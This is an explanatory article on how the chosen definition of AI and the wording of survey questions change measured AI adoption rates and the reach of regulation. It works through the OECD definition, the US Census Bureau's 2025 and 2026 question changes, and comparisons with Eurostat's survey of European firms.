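# How the definition of AI changes adoption statistics and the reach of regulation

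## What a definition of AI has to decide

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad label for computer systems that do things people associate with human thinking, such as recognising a face, estimating a risk or writing a letter. There is no single agreed definition, but statisticians need one because they cannot report how many firms use AI without telling those firms what to count. Legislators need one to set a law's scope, meaning the systems, firms or uses it applies to. Both have to draw a line somewhere between simple instructions written by a programmer and chatbots, and much of the software that businesses depend on lies near the middle. Moving the line can change a published statistic or a company's legal duties even if the software stays the same.

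### From fixed rules to boosted trees

Suppose a lender uses software to decide who gets a loan. The simplest software applies a fixed rule that turns down anyone who is under 18 or earns less than $15,000 a year. A person chose those numbers, and the software only checks applicants against them, without using data from past loans.

Logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method common in credit scoring, starts from the past loans. The lender gives the computer several thousand records, including which borrowers failed to repay. The computer then looks for a set of weights, one for each piece of information about the borrower, that makes the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. With invented numbers, the result might be:

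score = −3 + 0.04 × (debt payments as % of income) + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.1 × (years in current job)

An applicant who spends 40% of income on debt, has missed one payment and has been in the same job for four years scores −3 + 1.6 + 0.8 − 0.4 = −1. A score can take any value, so the method then turns it into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), where e is about 2.718

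For a score of −1 this comes to 27%. A second missed payment would raise the score to −0.2 and the probability to 45%.

Logistic regression is one of a family of methods called generalised linear models (GLMs). All of them start with a weighted sum like the one above, but they differ in the kind of outcome they predict and in how they turn the sum into a prediction. In linear regression, the sum is the prediction. Insurers, who rely on GLMs to set prices, often want to predict how many claims a driver will make in a year. That number cannot be negative, so they raise e to the power of the sum. If living in a city has a weight of 0.2, it multiplies the expected number of claims by about 1.22.

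Gradient boosting also fits a model to past data, but it adds up many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. Suppose 20% of past borrowers defaulted. The program begins by predicting 20% for everyone, then builds a tree to reduce the errors. The first tree adds 6 percentage points if the applicant has missed a payment and subtracts 2 if not. The predictions are now better, but still too low for people who spend more than 35% of their income on debt and have been in their job for less than five years. A second tree adds 8 points for that group and subtracts 2 for everyone else. A third, built to reduce the remaining errors, adds 4 points for loans above $20,000 and subtracts 1 for smaller ones. For the applicant from before, who asked for $10,000, the prediction goes from 20% to 26%, then 34%,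 then 33%. Real programs work the same way but build hundreds of trees, and they usually add the corrections to a score that they convert to a probability at the end.

In both methods, people choose the inputs, the computer sets the numbers, and the output is a probability. If machine learning means fitting a model to data instead of having people write every rule, then both are machine learning. They differ in whether an analyst has to specify combinations of inputs. In the logistic regression, a missed payment adds 0.8 to the score whatever else is true of the applicant, unless an analyst adds a term for, say, missed payments together with high debt. The boosted trees found the combination of high debt and a short time in the job without anyone suggesting it. But anyone can read the regression's four numbers off a single line, which nobody can do with several hundred trees.

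For these reasons, people often call the first method statistics and the second AI, but legal definitions do not always match this usage. *How VADER is your AI?* (2024) proposes a way to score definitions of AI for use in regulation, and warns that some would cover work from mathematics, statistics and engineering.

### The definition most laws borrow

The most influential definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of non-binding principles, currently counts a machine-based system as AI if, in pursuit of some objective, it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. Examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The definition adds that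 systems vary in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment, but it sets no minimum for either.

The 2019 version was narrower in places. It required objectives that humans had defined, and it mentioned neither inference nor content. Member countries revised it in November 2023. The OECD explains that objectives may now be implicit because a language model such as ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly in training, and that "content" was added to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text and images. The addition of "infers" matters most for borderline cases. In the OECD's account, a system infers when it computes an output by running an input through one or more models, as when a neural network takes in the pixels of a picture and names the object. Credit scoring fits this description just as well, because a formula turns the applicant's details into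 a probability, so it is hard to see how logistic regression could fall outside the definition.

A fixed rule is harder to classify. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that the OECD's 2019 background work allowed a model to rest on expert knowledge instead of data. A hand-written rule is arguably expert knowledge, so it could qualify. The Council of Europe (2024), a European human-rights organisation that adopted the OECD wording for its treaty on AI, takes the opposite view. Its explanatory report contrasts AI systems with simpler, traditional software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The OECD's explanatory memorandum (2024) was meant to clarify matters, but Sun and colleagues count five different senses of "model" in it, one of them broad enough to include any function from inputs to outputs.

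Many lawmakers borrowed the OECD definition partly because it already existed and governments had agreed to it. The Recommendation now has 47 adherents, according to the OECD. A shared definition also spares a company that sells in twenty countries from testing its product against twenty definitions. The Council of Europe treaty's drafters cited the quality of the OECD's expert work and the wish for common terms across borders. Lawmakers also influenced the OECD, which saw its 2023 revision as a chance to align its text with rules then under discussion in the EU and Japan. The final wording in the EU's AI Act is close to the OECD's. Sun and colleagues, who reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents, trace most definitions in regulations and standards back to the OECD.

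They also see a drawback. The OECD wrote its definition for voluntary principles and deliberately left liability aside, so an open-ended phrase did little harm. In a binding law, the same phrase has to determine who has which obligations to whom.

Statisticians have borrowed less from the OECD's definition. Ek and Montagnier (2021), in *AI Measurement in ICT Usage Surveys*, compared nine definitions, most of them from national statistical offices. Some were close to the OECD's, but others, such as those of France, Israel and Japan, were quite different. In 2025 an expert group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, considered the OECD definition for household surveys but chose another. The ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025) describes AI as technologies that imitate "logical reasoning, learning, planning and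 creativity", and advises against showing respondents even that sort of language.

### The choices inside a definition

One way to define AI is by technique. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, names technologies such as text mining, computer vision, speech recognition and machine learning. A list is easy to apply, but what counts as AI depends on which techniques are on it. The Canadian government's definition of an automated decision system, quoted in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, includes rules-based systems and regression as well as neural networks. All three of the loan methods above would qualify.

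Another way is to define AI by what a system does, regardless of how it does it. France's statistical office did this in 2019, with a definition that covers technologies for computerising cognitive tasks that humans traditionally performed. Such a definition needs less updating as techniques change, but it is very wide. It includes even software that applies a fixed eligibility rule, since a clerk with a checklist could do the same task.

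Purpose can narrow the definition further. A legislator may want to regulate a system only when someone uses it for hiring or lending, and a statistical office may want to count only AI that helps produce goods or services. The same software is then included or excluded depending on how it is used.

A definition also has to decide whether to include systems that leave part of the work to people. The Canadian definition covers technology that assists human judgement as well as technology that replaces it, so it includes a program whose score a loan officer merely consults. Without the word "assists", it might not. The OECD's 2019 background report described an AI system as having sensors, a logic and actuators (the parts that act on the world). Sun and colleagues observe that a credit-scoring program has no actuator of its own, because bank staff approve or refuse the loan. But the report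 also allowed humans to serve as sensors and actuators, so its description still covers the program.

The remaining choice is how much use counts as adoption. People who agree on which systems are AI can still disagree on whether a firm uses it, for example when the firm is only running a trial or has one employee who uses a chatbot. *A.I. Adoption in America Who What and Where* (2024), using American data for 2017, separates firms that were only testing AI from those that used it in more than a quarter of their production. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a far lower figure for American factories when they weighted adoption by intensity than when they counted any use. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, complains that studies often use "adopting", "using", "investing in" and "innovating with" AI interchangeably,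 and rarely state which of these their data record.

People and firms can also use AI without knowing it, as when a company buys accounting software that contains a fraud detector. Statistics Sweden tells firms to leave out unintentional use, such as online search engines, and the ITU group recommends asking households only about conscious use. This is sensible because people cannot report what they have not noticed, but it means that surveys miss some use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) notes that a European survey of workers picks up the tools they are aware of but misses AI embedded in background processes. A law can apply to an embedded system even if nobody at the firm has noticed it.

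Respondents may not follow the official definition. Ek and Montagnier report that when Statistics Sweden tested its wording on 15 firms and five public bodies, people who did not work directly with digital technology paid more attention to the examples than to the definition. They might therefore treat the examples as a list of requirements.

### One lender, five systems

An invented lender shows how much these choices matter. It runs five systems:

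- an eligibility rule, written by staff, that automatically rejects applicants who are under 18 or earn too little
- a credit score from a logistic regression, which a loan officer reads before deciding
- a gradient-boosted fraud model that blocks suspicious applications with no person involved
- a CV-ranking tool, built on a language model, that puts job applicants in order for a recruiter
- a chatbot, still on trial, that answers customers' questions

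| What counts as AI | Eligibility rule | Credit score | Fraud model | CV tool | Chatbot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that generates text or images for users | no | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Models fitted to data that judge creditworthiness or job applicants | no | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
| Models fitted to data that act without a person | no | no | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Machine learning, leaving out ordinary statistical models | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
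| Any model fitted to data | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Any software that does a task staff used to do | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |

The two definitions that each count two AI systems have no system in common, so a regulator and a statistician could both report that the lender has two AI systems and mean entirely different software. If only established use counts, the chatbot trial is excluded, and the lender has no AI under the first definition.

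A yes-or-no survey of firms would hide most of this. If trials count, the lender answers yes under all six definitions and is recorded as one adopter, though an inventory of individual applications could list it five times. A smaller rival with only the eligibility rule and the credit score would answer yes under three definitions and no under the other three. In a yes-or-no survey, the wording of the definition therefore matters most for firms with little AI or only borderline systems.

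### The adoption rate as a fraction

The figure that usually reaches the newspapers is the adoption rate, the share of firms recorded as using AI:

adoption rate = firms whose use counts as AI use / firms in the group surveyed

All the choices above affect the numerator of the adoption rate, which is the number of firms counted as using AI. Suppose there are 1,000 firms, of which 900 have fewer than ten employees and 100 have ten or more. If ordinary statistical models do not count as AI, 45 of the small firms and 20 of the larger ones use it, and the rate is 65/1,000, or 6.5%. If they do count, another 30 small firms and 15 larger ones are included, and the rate is 11%. Changing what counts as use can have an effect at least as large. Castellacci cites American figures of 7% when the question is about producing goods or services and 17% when it is about any business function.

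The denominator depends on whom the statisticians survey. If they leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, the narrower definition gives 20/100, or 20%, instead of 6.5%, even though no firm has changed its software or its answer. Japan's official survey left out every firm with fewer than 100 employees, which clearly raised its rate, as Ek and Montagnier note. South Korea counted establishments, meaning individual workplaces, instead of firms. A company that uses AI in one of its ten branches counts as one adopter out of one firm, but one out of ten establishments.

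Statisticians can also weight each firm by its number of employees, which gives an employment-weighted rate. Suppose the small firms in the example have four employees each and the larger ones have 64. The 65 firms that use AI under the narrower definition then employ 1,460 of the 10,000 workers, so the rate is 14.6%. This is the share of workers whose firms use AI, not the share who use it themselves. *A.I. Adoption in America Who What and Where* reports that just under 6% of American firms used AI in 2017, but the employment-weighted rate was just over 18%.

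## The US Census Bureau changes one phrase in its question

In the autumn of 2025, the official AI adoption rate among American firms rose from about 10% to about 17% in six weeks, mostly because the US Census Bureau changed the wording of its question. It had asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and now asked whether they used it "in any of its business functions". The Bureau kept the same examples to explain what AI is, so it changed its definition of use but not its definition of AI.

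### The survey and its first question

The figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Bureau sends every two weeks to about 200,000 businesses with employees. Six groups of that size take turns, so each firm receives the survey once every 12 weeks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) puts the response rate at about 16% for the first waves that asked about AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports about 20,000 responses per survey, which suggests the rate was closer to 10% by the end of 2025. The Bureau weights the answers to represent American firms as a whole.

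From September 2023, the survey asked businesses whether they had used AI in producing goods or services in the last two weeks. The question's examples were "machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents, voice recognition, etc." Firms could answer yes, no or "do not know".

The Bureau chose the narrow phrase deliberately because, according to Allen, it wanted to capture significant use. Bonney and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Bureau, acknowledged that the rate might exclude incidental use and AI embedded in software that firms buy.

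In the survey's first results, Bonney and colleagues found that 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023 and 5.4% at the end of February 2024. Over that period the rate ranged from 1.4% in construction and agriculture to 18.1% in the information sector, which includes software and media companies. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two connected straight lines to the series and found that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. Poleg found that date by searching the data, so it is only a rough guide. By September 2025 the rate had reached about 10%.

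The 3.7% is not directly comparable with the figure of just under 6% that *A.I. Adoption in America* gives for 2017. The 2017 figure leaves out firms that answered "do not know", while the BTOS rate keeps them in the denominator. When Bonney and colleagues treated both surveys alike, they found that AI use was substantially higher in 2023–24 than in 2016–18. The choice still affected the rate in late 2025, when about 10–11% of BTOS respondents did not know whether their firm used AI. Leaving them out would have raised the rate from 17.5% to nearly 20%.

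### Why some users answered no

Before adding a question to a survey, the Bureau normally tests it in cognitive interviews, in which people answer the question and explain how they understood it. In the 2023 tests, most people understood the AI questions. The most common difficulty was deciding what counts as AI, so the Bureau added a link to a definition. Some respondents worked in accounts and knew little about their firm's technology, but the tests suggested they would choose "do not know".

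Later interviews exposed a problem with the other half of the question. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's document on the change. Some respondents thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as a producer of goods or services. Others first answered no but turned out to use AI for hiring, accounting, project management or research, or to have it inside their everyday software.

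The old rate was probably too low even by its own definition. A consultant who answered no because "producing" sounds like factory work misread the question, since the Bureau meant to count services too. But a bakery that used AI only to screen job applicants was right to answer no, because screening is not part of making bread. The new wording corrects the misreading and also counts more kinds of use, but the published figures do not separate the two effects.

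The old question did not clearly separate production from the rest of the business, so some firms may have interpreted it broadly. Bonney and colleagues found that marketing automation was among the most common uses reported by firms with AI. Marketing is part of production for an advertising agency, but not for most firms.

### From 10% to 17%

The Bureau began using the new phrase on November 17, 2025. The first survey to use it covered the two weeks up to November 16 and gave a rate of 17.3%, according to Goldschlag, who compared the two wordings for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The rate averaged about 18% over the last four surveys of the year.

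At the invented lender with five systems, the language model that ranks CVs is a hiring tool, so it did not count under the old question but does under the new one. The gradient-boosted fraud model is arguably part of providing loans and counts under both. The logistic regression credit score remains as uncertain as before. It helps to provide loans, but whether it counts depends on whether the person filling in the form regards it as machine learning, which the new phrase does not clarify. The lender as a whole would answer yes both times, but a firm whose only AI is a CV-ranking tool would switch from no to yes without having changed anything.

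Real growth can explain only a little of the jump. The last survey with the old wording covered a period that ended on October 5, and the federal government was shut down during the gap that followed. At Poleg's rate of 4.4 points a year, six weeks of growth would add about half a point, but the total rise was more than seven points.

When the Bureau changed the phrase on November 17, it also added a long supplement on AI, with questions about 15 business functions such as marketing and human resources. It estimated in its *Non-Substantive Change Request*, the filing that sought approval for the final version, that the supplement would take 20 minutes. Questions like these might remind people of uses they had forgotten. If that were the main cause of the jump, the rate should have dropped back after the supplement ended in January 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*,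 which tabulates the Bureau's releases, shows the rate falling from 18.9% to 17.5% at that point, but returning to 18.9% a month later. The supplement can hardly account for more than a percentage point or so of the jump.

### Which firms the new phrase added

Allen compared the two wordings in five large industries. In relative terms, the rate rose most in manufacturing, by 159% (7.5 percentage points). It rose least in professional services, which include law firms, consultancies and engineers, by 47% (10.6 points). These figures imply that the rate went from about 5% to about 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to about 33% in professional services.

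The likely reason is that the two industries produce different things. Lawyers and consultants sell analysis and documents, so much of their AI use was already part of producing a service. The old question would not have counted a furniture maker as an AI user if it used AI only to write advertisements and forecast its cash flow.

Goldschlag puts the standard error of the sector figures, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate, at 1 to 3 points. The gap of about three points between the two industries' jumps could therefore be chance, but the relative difference is large enough to make chance a less likely explanation.

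Reported AI use also rose more among large firms than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the rate by firm size, averaging six surveys at a time. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February 2026. This increase includes a few months of real growth, but is still much steeper than the national one.

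The word "any" makes firms with many business functions more likely to answer yes. Suppose each function has a 5% chance of using AI, independently of the others. A firm with two functions then has a 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, chance of using AI somewhere, while a firm with ten has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance. Functions within a real firm influence one another, so the true effect is probably weaker. A yes also doesn't show how many workers are involved. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the supplement, reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

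### Joining the two series

After the change, the Bureau stopped asking the old question and published answers to the new one as a new series. This change of method created a break in series, meaning that earlier and later figures are not comparable. Anyone who wants a continuous series from 2023 to the present has to estimate how firms would have answered the new question before the change.

The simplest methods use the two figures on either side of the break, rounded here to 10% and 17%. One multiplies every old figure by their ratio, and the other adds their difference:

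ratio method: adjusted rate = old rate × 17/10

difference method: adjusted rate = old rate + 7 percentage points

| Date | Old question | Ratio method | Difference method |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| September 2025 | 10% | 17% | 17% |

Both methods are set up to give 17% at the end, but over the two years adoption nearly tripled under the ratio method and rose by about 60% under the difference method.

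The ratio method assumes that for every ten firms that said yes to the old question, another seven would always have said yes only to the new one. The difference method assumes that this second group was always 7% of all firms. If so, the group was almost twice as large in September 2023 as the group using AI in production, and stayed the same size for two years while use in production nearly tripled. That is hard to believe, given how quickly chatbots spread through offices in those years.

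The ratio method is more plausible, but it may also be wrong. If office use grew faster than use in production, the second group was proportionally smaller in 2023, and even 6.3% is too high. The only firm limit is a minimum of 3.7% for September 2023. A firm that uses AI to produce something also uses it in a business function, so the new question should never give a lower rate than the old one if people answer both correctly.

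Multiplying also breaks down at high rates, since 60% would become 102%. Statisticians can avoid this by adjusting the odds, which are the number of firms that say yes for each firm that does not. The odds are 0.111 at 10% and 0.205 at 17%, so the new wording multiplies them by about 1.84. Applying that multiplier to September 2023 gives 6.6%, close to the ratio method's answer. However, this method also assumes that its multiplier never changed.

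Any real growth in adoption between the last old survey and the first new one makes all these calculations less accurate. If adoption rose by half a percentage point in those six weeks, the old question would have given 10.5% in mid-November. The ratio would then be 1.62 and the difference 6.5 points, which lowers the estimates for September 2023 to 6.0% and 10.2%. The correction is small because the gap was short, but the half-point rise is a guess based on the earlier trend.

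A national adjustment also cannot correct the figures for individual industries, because Allen's results imply a ratio of about 2.6 for manufacturing and 1.5 for professional services. The national ratio also varies by survey question. For the question about whether firms expect to use AI in the next six months, the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports about 14% before the change and 21% after it, a ratio of 1.5.

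### The argument over the lost trend

Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, had criticised the old question for almost a year and welcomed the new one. Ramp, which sells software for managing business spending, publishes a rival index of AI adoption based on what companies pay for. The index stood at 46.6% in December 2025. Kharazian is therefore not a neutral judge, but the Bureau's own interviews support the complaint that the phrase "goods and services" confused people. Some critics say the new wording picks up weaker uses of AI. Kharazian replies that a large share of American work takes place in back offices, where AI is already changing what people do.

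Ramp also reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change. The economist told Kharazian that the Bureau would have to start again and would lose the ability to track how adoption had grown since 2023.

The older data is still useful, so Kharazian goes too far in describing it as essentially worthless after such a change. It shows how use in production grew between 2023 and 2025, and researchers can still test ideas on it. Goldschlag, for example, found that the share of firms planning to use AI began to climb in August 2024, about six months before actual use sped up. However, researchers can no longer compare growth before and after November 2025.

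That comparison affects whether adoption appears to be speeding up. Under the new question, the rate rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in the 46 weeks to October 4, 2026, a pace of about 8.3 points a year. The old series had been growing by 4.4 points a year. The difference method leaves that earlier pace unchanged, which would mean adoption is now growing almost twice as fast as before. The ratio method converts it to 7.5 points a year, which would mean growth has hardly sped up.

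The Bureau could have measured the effect of the wording in November 2025 by asking a random half of the firms the old question and the rest the new one. Both halves would have reported on the same two weeks, so real growth in AI use could not have affected the comparison. With about 10,000 answers to each version, the measured gap would have had a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point if the answers were a simple random sample, and the Bureau's weighting would have widened it somewhat. The Bureau could also have asked every firm both questions, but the first answer might then have influenced the second.

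A single split survey would have shown the size of the wording effect in November 2025, but not directly in 2023. To estimate the earlier effect, the Bureau would have needed to keep the split going for a year or so as adoption rose. A gap that grew in proportion to the old rate would have supported the ratio method, while one that stayed at 7 points would have supported the difference method. The figures would have been noisier during the split, because halving the sample raises standard errors by about 40%. That matters little for the national rate but a lot for sectors where the error is already 3 points.

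### A second rewording

Less than a year later, the Bureau changed the question again. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". The order also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Without waiting for that definition, the Bureau began asking firms on October 19 whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called AI.

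This time the Bureau kept the phrase about business functions and changed the examples. It replaced "machine learning" and "natural language processing" with applications such as data analysis, customer service and "AI-powered forecasting or pricing". For borderline systems, this could matter as much as the first change. A lender unsure whether its logistic regression counted as AI could previously find "machine learning" among the examples. An insurer that sets prices with a generalized linear model will now find pricing on the list, but only if it is AI-powered, so the example doesn't help the insurer decide whether its model counts as AI.

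So far the adoption rate has barely moved. Kent Applied's table shows 24.6% in the last survey with the old name, 24.2% in the first with the new one, and 25.0% in the latest listed, which covers the two weeks ending November 1, 2026. Changes of that size are normal from one survey to the next. The wording could still have had an effect, because the grander new name may have discouraged some firms from answering yes while the longer list of examples reminded others of something they use.

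The new wording may have confused some firms. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "do not know" rose to 13.9% after the change, from 10–11% in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new wording caused the rise, and the Bureau again switched every firm at once, leaving no firms on the old wording for comparison.

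## Why European firms appeared to be ahead of American ones

In early 2025, official surveys of firms recorded about 20% of EU firms as using AI, compared with about 7% of American firms. Surveys of workers showed the opposite. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) asked workers in the United States and six European countries whether they used generative AI for their job. In early 2026, 43% of the Americans said yes, compared with an average of 32% across the European countries. The results conflict mainly because the two firm surveys asked different questions.

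The worker comparison is the more reliable of the two because everyone answered the same question. The 2026 survey had about 3,000 respondents in each country, and the share of workers using generative AI was lower in all six European countries than in the US, ranging from 26% in Italy to 36% in the UK. Americans also spent more of their working time using AI, 5.2% of all hours, about double the share in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands. The survey is limited because it recruited people from an online panel and asked only about generative AI, so a bank clerk whose employer runs a gradient-boosted fraud model would answer no.

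### The European survey

Eurostat coordinates a yearly survey of how firms use information technology, which national statistical offices carry out with a common model questionnaire. It covers firms with ten or more employees and self-employed persons. In 2025 the offices surveyed 157,000 of the EU's 1.53 million such firms, according to Eurostat (2025). The questionnaire lists eight technologies and asks firms to tick all those they use:

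- analysis of written language, such as text mining
- speech recognition
- generation of text, speech or program code
- generation of pictures, video or sound
- recognition of objects or people in images
- machine learning, such as deep learning, for data analysis
- automation of workflows or help with decisions
- machines that move autonomously, such as self-driving vehicles and drones

A firm that ticks at least one item counts as an AI user, whatever it uses the technology for. Only these firms then answer questions about purpose, which cover seven business functions, including marketing, production, logistics and accounting.

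The American figure comes from the Census Bureau's BTOS, which at the time asked a narrower question:

| | BTOS, early 2025 | Eurostat survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | One question about AI, with a few examples | List of eight technologies |
| Use that counts | Producing goods or services | Any business purpose |
| Period | Last two weeks | Current use |
| Intended respondent | Not specified | Person in charge of IT, or the head of a small firm |
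| Firms covered | All sizes | Ten or more people |
| Result | 7% | 20% |

### From 7% to 34%

To compare like with like, Bick and colleagues began with production, the only use that both surveys measured. In the EU, about 21% of the firms that used AI used it in production, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), a summary by the same economists. Marketing and sales were more common, at 35%, as was the organisation of business processes, at 31%. The share of all EU firms using AI in production was therefore:

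20% × 0.21 = 4.2%

The American rate for production was 7%, so on this measure the US was ahead, as in the worker survey. Among European countries, only Sweden and Austria had higher rates.

Bick and colleagues then estimated how many American firms would have said yes if asked whether they used AI for any purpose. In Europe, firms using AI for any purpose were on average five times as numerous as those using it in production, and the two rates were strongly correlated across countries (0.86). From this relationship, the economists projected that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose, close to the 35% given by multiplying 7% by five. That would put the US level with the Netherlands and well above the EU average.

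In November 2025, the Census Bureau switched to asking about AI use in any business function, which made it possible to check the projection. The new question gave an adoption rate of 17%, half the projected rate.

The miss was larger than that, because the projection used the rate from early 2025 but was checked in November. By October, the American rate for production had risen to 10%, from which the St. Louis Fed summary projects 45.4%. That figure is less reliable than the 34% because it extrapolates beyond the European data, in which no country had a production rate above about 9%. Still, the European ratio clearly did not hold in the American survey, where the broad question found only about 1.7 times as many AI users as the narrow one, compared with about five times as many in Europe.

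### Why the projection missed

One possible reason is firm size, since the BTOS includes very small firms and the European survey leaves them out. Bick and colleagues recalculated the American figures for firms with at least ten employees:

| American firms | Rate for production | Projected rate for any purpose | Rate found in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 7.0% | 34.0% | 17.3% |
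| Ten or more employees | 6.3% | 30.0% | 19.4% |

They conclude that size does not materially affect the comparison. Each figure moves by only a few points, but the projection falls while the measured rate rises, so the gap between them shrinks from 16.7 points to 10.6, which means size accounts for more than a third of it. The two rates move in opposite directions because firms with one to four employees had above-average AI use under the old question but below-average use under the new one.

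Another possible reason is that firms may report more AI use when they are given a list of technologies than when they are asked a single question. A manager asked about "AI" has to think of everything that might count, and may overlook the sales team's dictation software, which a question about speech recognition would bring to mind. The BTOS provides some evidence for this. Between December 2023 and February 2024, it included a supplement that asked firms which of 18 named technologies they used in producing goods or services. The supplement gave a rate of 8.8%, compared with 5.0% from the standard question over the same period.

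Besides including the list, the supplement covered the last six months, while the standard question covered only the last two weeks. A firm that used AI in January but not in February could have answered yes to the supplement and no to the standard question. This makes it impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the list. The problem is less serious for the transatlantic comparison, because the European survey also combines a list with a looser period.

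Together, the two changes multiplied the American rate by 1.76. If they had the same effect on the 19.4% rate found among larger firms in November 2025, that rate would rise to about 34%. This is above the projected 30% but well below the 45.4% projected from the October figure. The calculation is rough because the multiplier comes from an earlier period and a question about production.

A higher rate is not necessarily more accurate. A list can remind people of AI they had forgotten, but it can also lead them to tick things that are not AI. For example, a firm whose software follows a few hand-written rules might tick the European item on automating workflows. Lists can also omit technologies, as the European one once did with image generators.

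Who fills in the form may also affect the results. In its model questionnaire, Eurostat asks for a decision-maker responsible for IT, or the owner or managing director in a smaller firm, and rules out anyone who deals only with accounts. The BTOS has no such rule. An IT manager would probably know of more uses of AI, but neither survey has measured how much difference this makes.

### Whether the European ratio applies to the US

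Multiplying the American rate by five would be risky even if the firms and respondents were identical, because the two questions about production were different. European firms could report AI used for marketing under marketing, but American firms had only the production question, so they could report a marketing tool only there, as many seem to have done.

The European examples of production use also sound industrial. They include predictive maintenance, defect detection and robotic assembly. A European consultancy that writes reports with a chatbot might therefore not count this as production use, although an American one could reasonably say that it used AI to produce a service. Both differences would raise the American production rate relative to the European one, and so make the projection too high.

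Firms that wrongly answered yes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the European ratio of use for any purpose to use for production, about 4.8, applied to the US, a rate of 17.3% for any purpose would imply that 3.6% of firms used AI for production. The BTOS found 10%, so almost two-thirds of the firms that said yes would have to have been reporting something other than production. That seems too many, especially as the Census Bureau's interviews also found firms that wrongly answered no.

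The ratio also varied within Europe. A correlation of 0.86 means that the production rate accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in the any-purpose rate between countries (0.86² = 0.74). The rest depends on factors such as which industries a country has and what its firms do with AI. American firms might concentrate more of their AI use in production than European firms do.

The 34% is therefore an estimate of what the European questionnaire would have found if American firms had resembled European ones. The November result does not fully test this estimate. A better test would be to give half of the BTOS sample Eurostat's list.

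Bick and colleagues conclude that the US leads Europe among both workers and firms. The evidence is strong for workers but weaker for firms, because the US lead in using AI in production may partly reflect differences between the survey questions. On the broader measure, 19.4% of US firms with ten or more employees used AI, about the same as the 20% in the EU. The US figure is more than half a year newer, which favours the US, but it comes from a question that probably counts fewer firms as users.

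The same analysis also addresses why 35% to 40% of American workers used AI when only 5% to 7% of firms said they did. In Europe, where the firm survey covers AI use for any purpose, worker adoption was on average only 4 points higher than firm adoption. The St. Louis Fed summary concludes that the American disconnect was "mostly illusory" and came from the narrow question. The narrow question clearly contributed, but 43% of workers against 17% of firms is still a wide gap. Some of that gap is expected, because large firms use AI more and the adoption rate doesn't account for how many people they employ.

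### How the European list has changed

Eurostat has also changed its questions over time. Ek and Montagnier report that in 2020 it spread its AI questions among those on subjects such as big data and robotics, because it found the proposed definitions of AI too complicated. In 2021 it introduced a separate set of AI questions with a list of seven technologies, and in 2025 it added an eighth, the generation of pictures, video or sound.

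| Survey year | Technologies listed | EU adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 7.7% |
| 2023 | 7 | about 8% |
| 2024 | 7 | 13.5% |
| 2025 | 8 | 19.95% |

The first figure comes from the European Data Portal, the second from Bick and colleagues, and the last two from Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Some of the 6.5-point rise in 2025 may come from the longer list, because a firm that used AI only to make pictures would have counted as a non-user in 2024 and as a user in 2025. The newspaper reports that Eurostat saw the rise as a sign of growing momentum.

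The German results give an idea of how much the new item raised the total. In 2025, 26% of German firms ticked at least one item and 14% ticked the new one. Since 14% ticked text mining, the total would have been at least 14% without the new item, so the item added at most 12 points. The real effect was probably much smaller. The shares for the eight items add up to 67%, so the average AI user ticked between two and three of them and would usually have counted without the new one. Statistical offices could measure the effect exactly by counting the firms that ticked only the new item.

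Some older items have also become broader. The 2021 item on generating written or spoken language did not mention program code, but the 2025 version does. That could matter for a software company whose programmers use an AI assistant.

In its general notes on the survey, Eurostat warns that better questions can break a time series and that new definitions limit comparisons over time. The notes do not list a break for AI in 2025, but they direct readers to annexes and notes on individual variables for details. A reader who sees only the headline figures would not learn that the list had changed.

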